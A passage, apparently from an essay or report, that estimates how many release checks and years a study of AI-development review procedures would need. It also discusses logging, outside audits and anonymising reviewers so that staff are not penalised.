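If a release produced 40 suitable checks, the simpler study with 780 observations would take about 20 releases. A company with six major releases a year would need more than three years, and its rules might change several times before the study ended. Several companies could pool their data, or one company could include minor updates. Either approach would still need enough different people, because 390 checks by the same ten senior researchers would be limited evidence about senior researchers in general.

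Some of the data may soon exist, because Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI-development activities. About once a year, it will also commission an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewers could also examine who did each check. If managers could use the results against staff, people may start filling in the log more carefully than they do the checks, so the company should keep individual names from managers, much as airlines do with cockpit observations.
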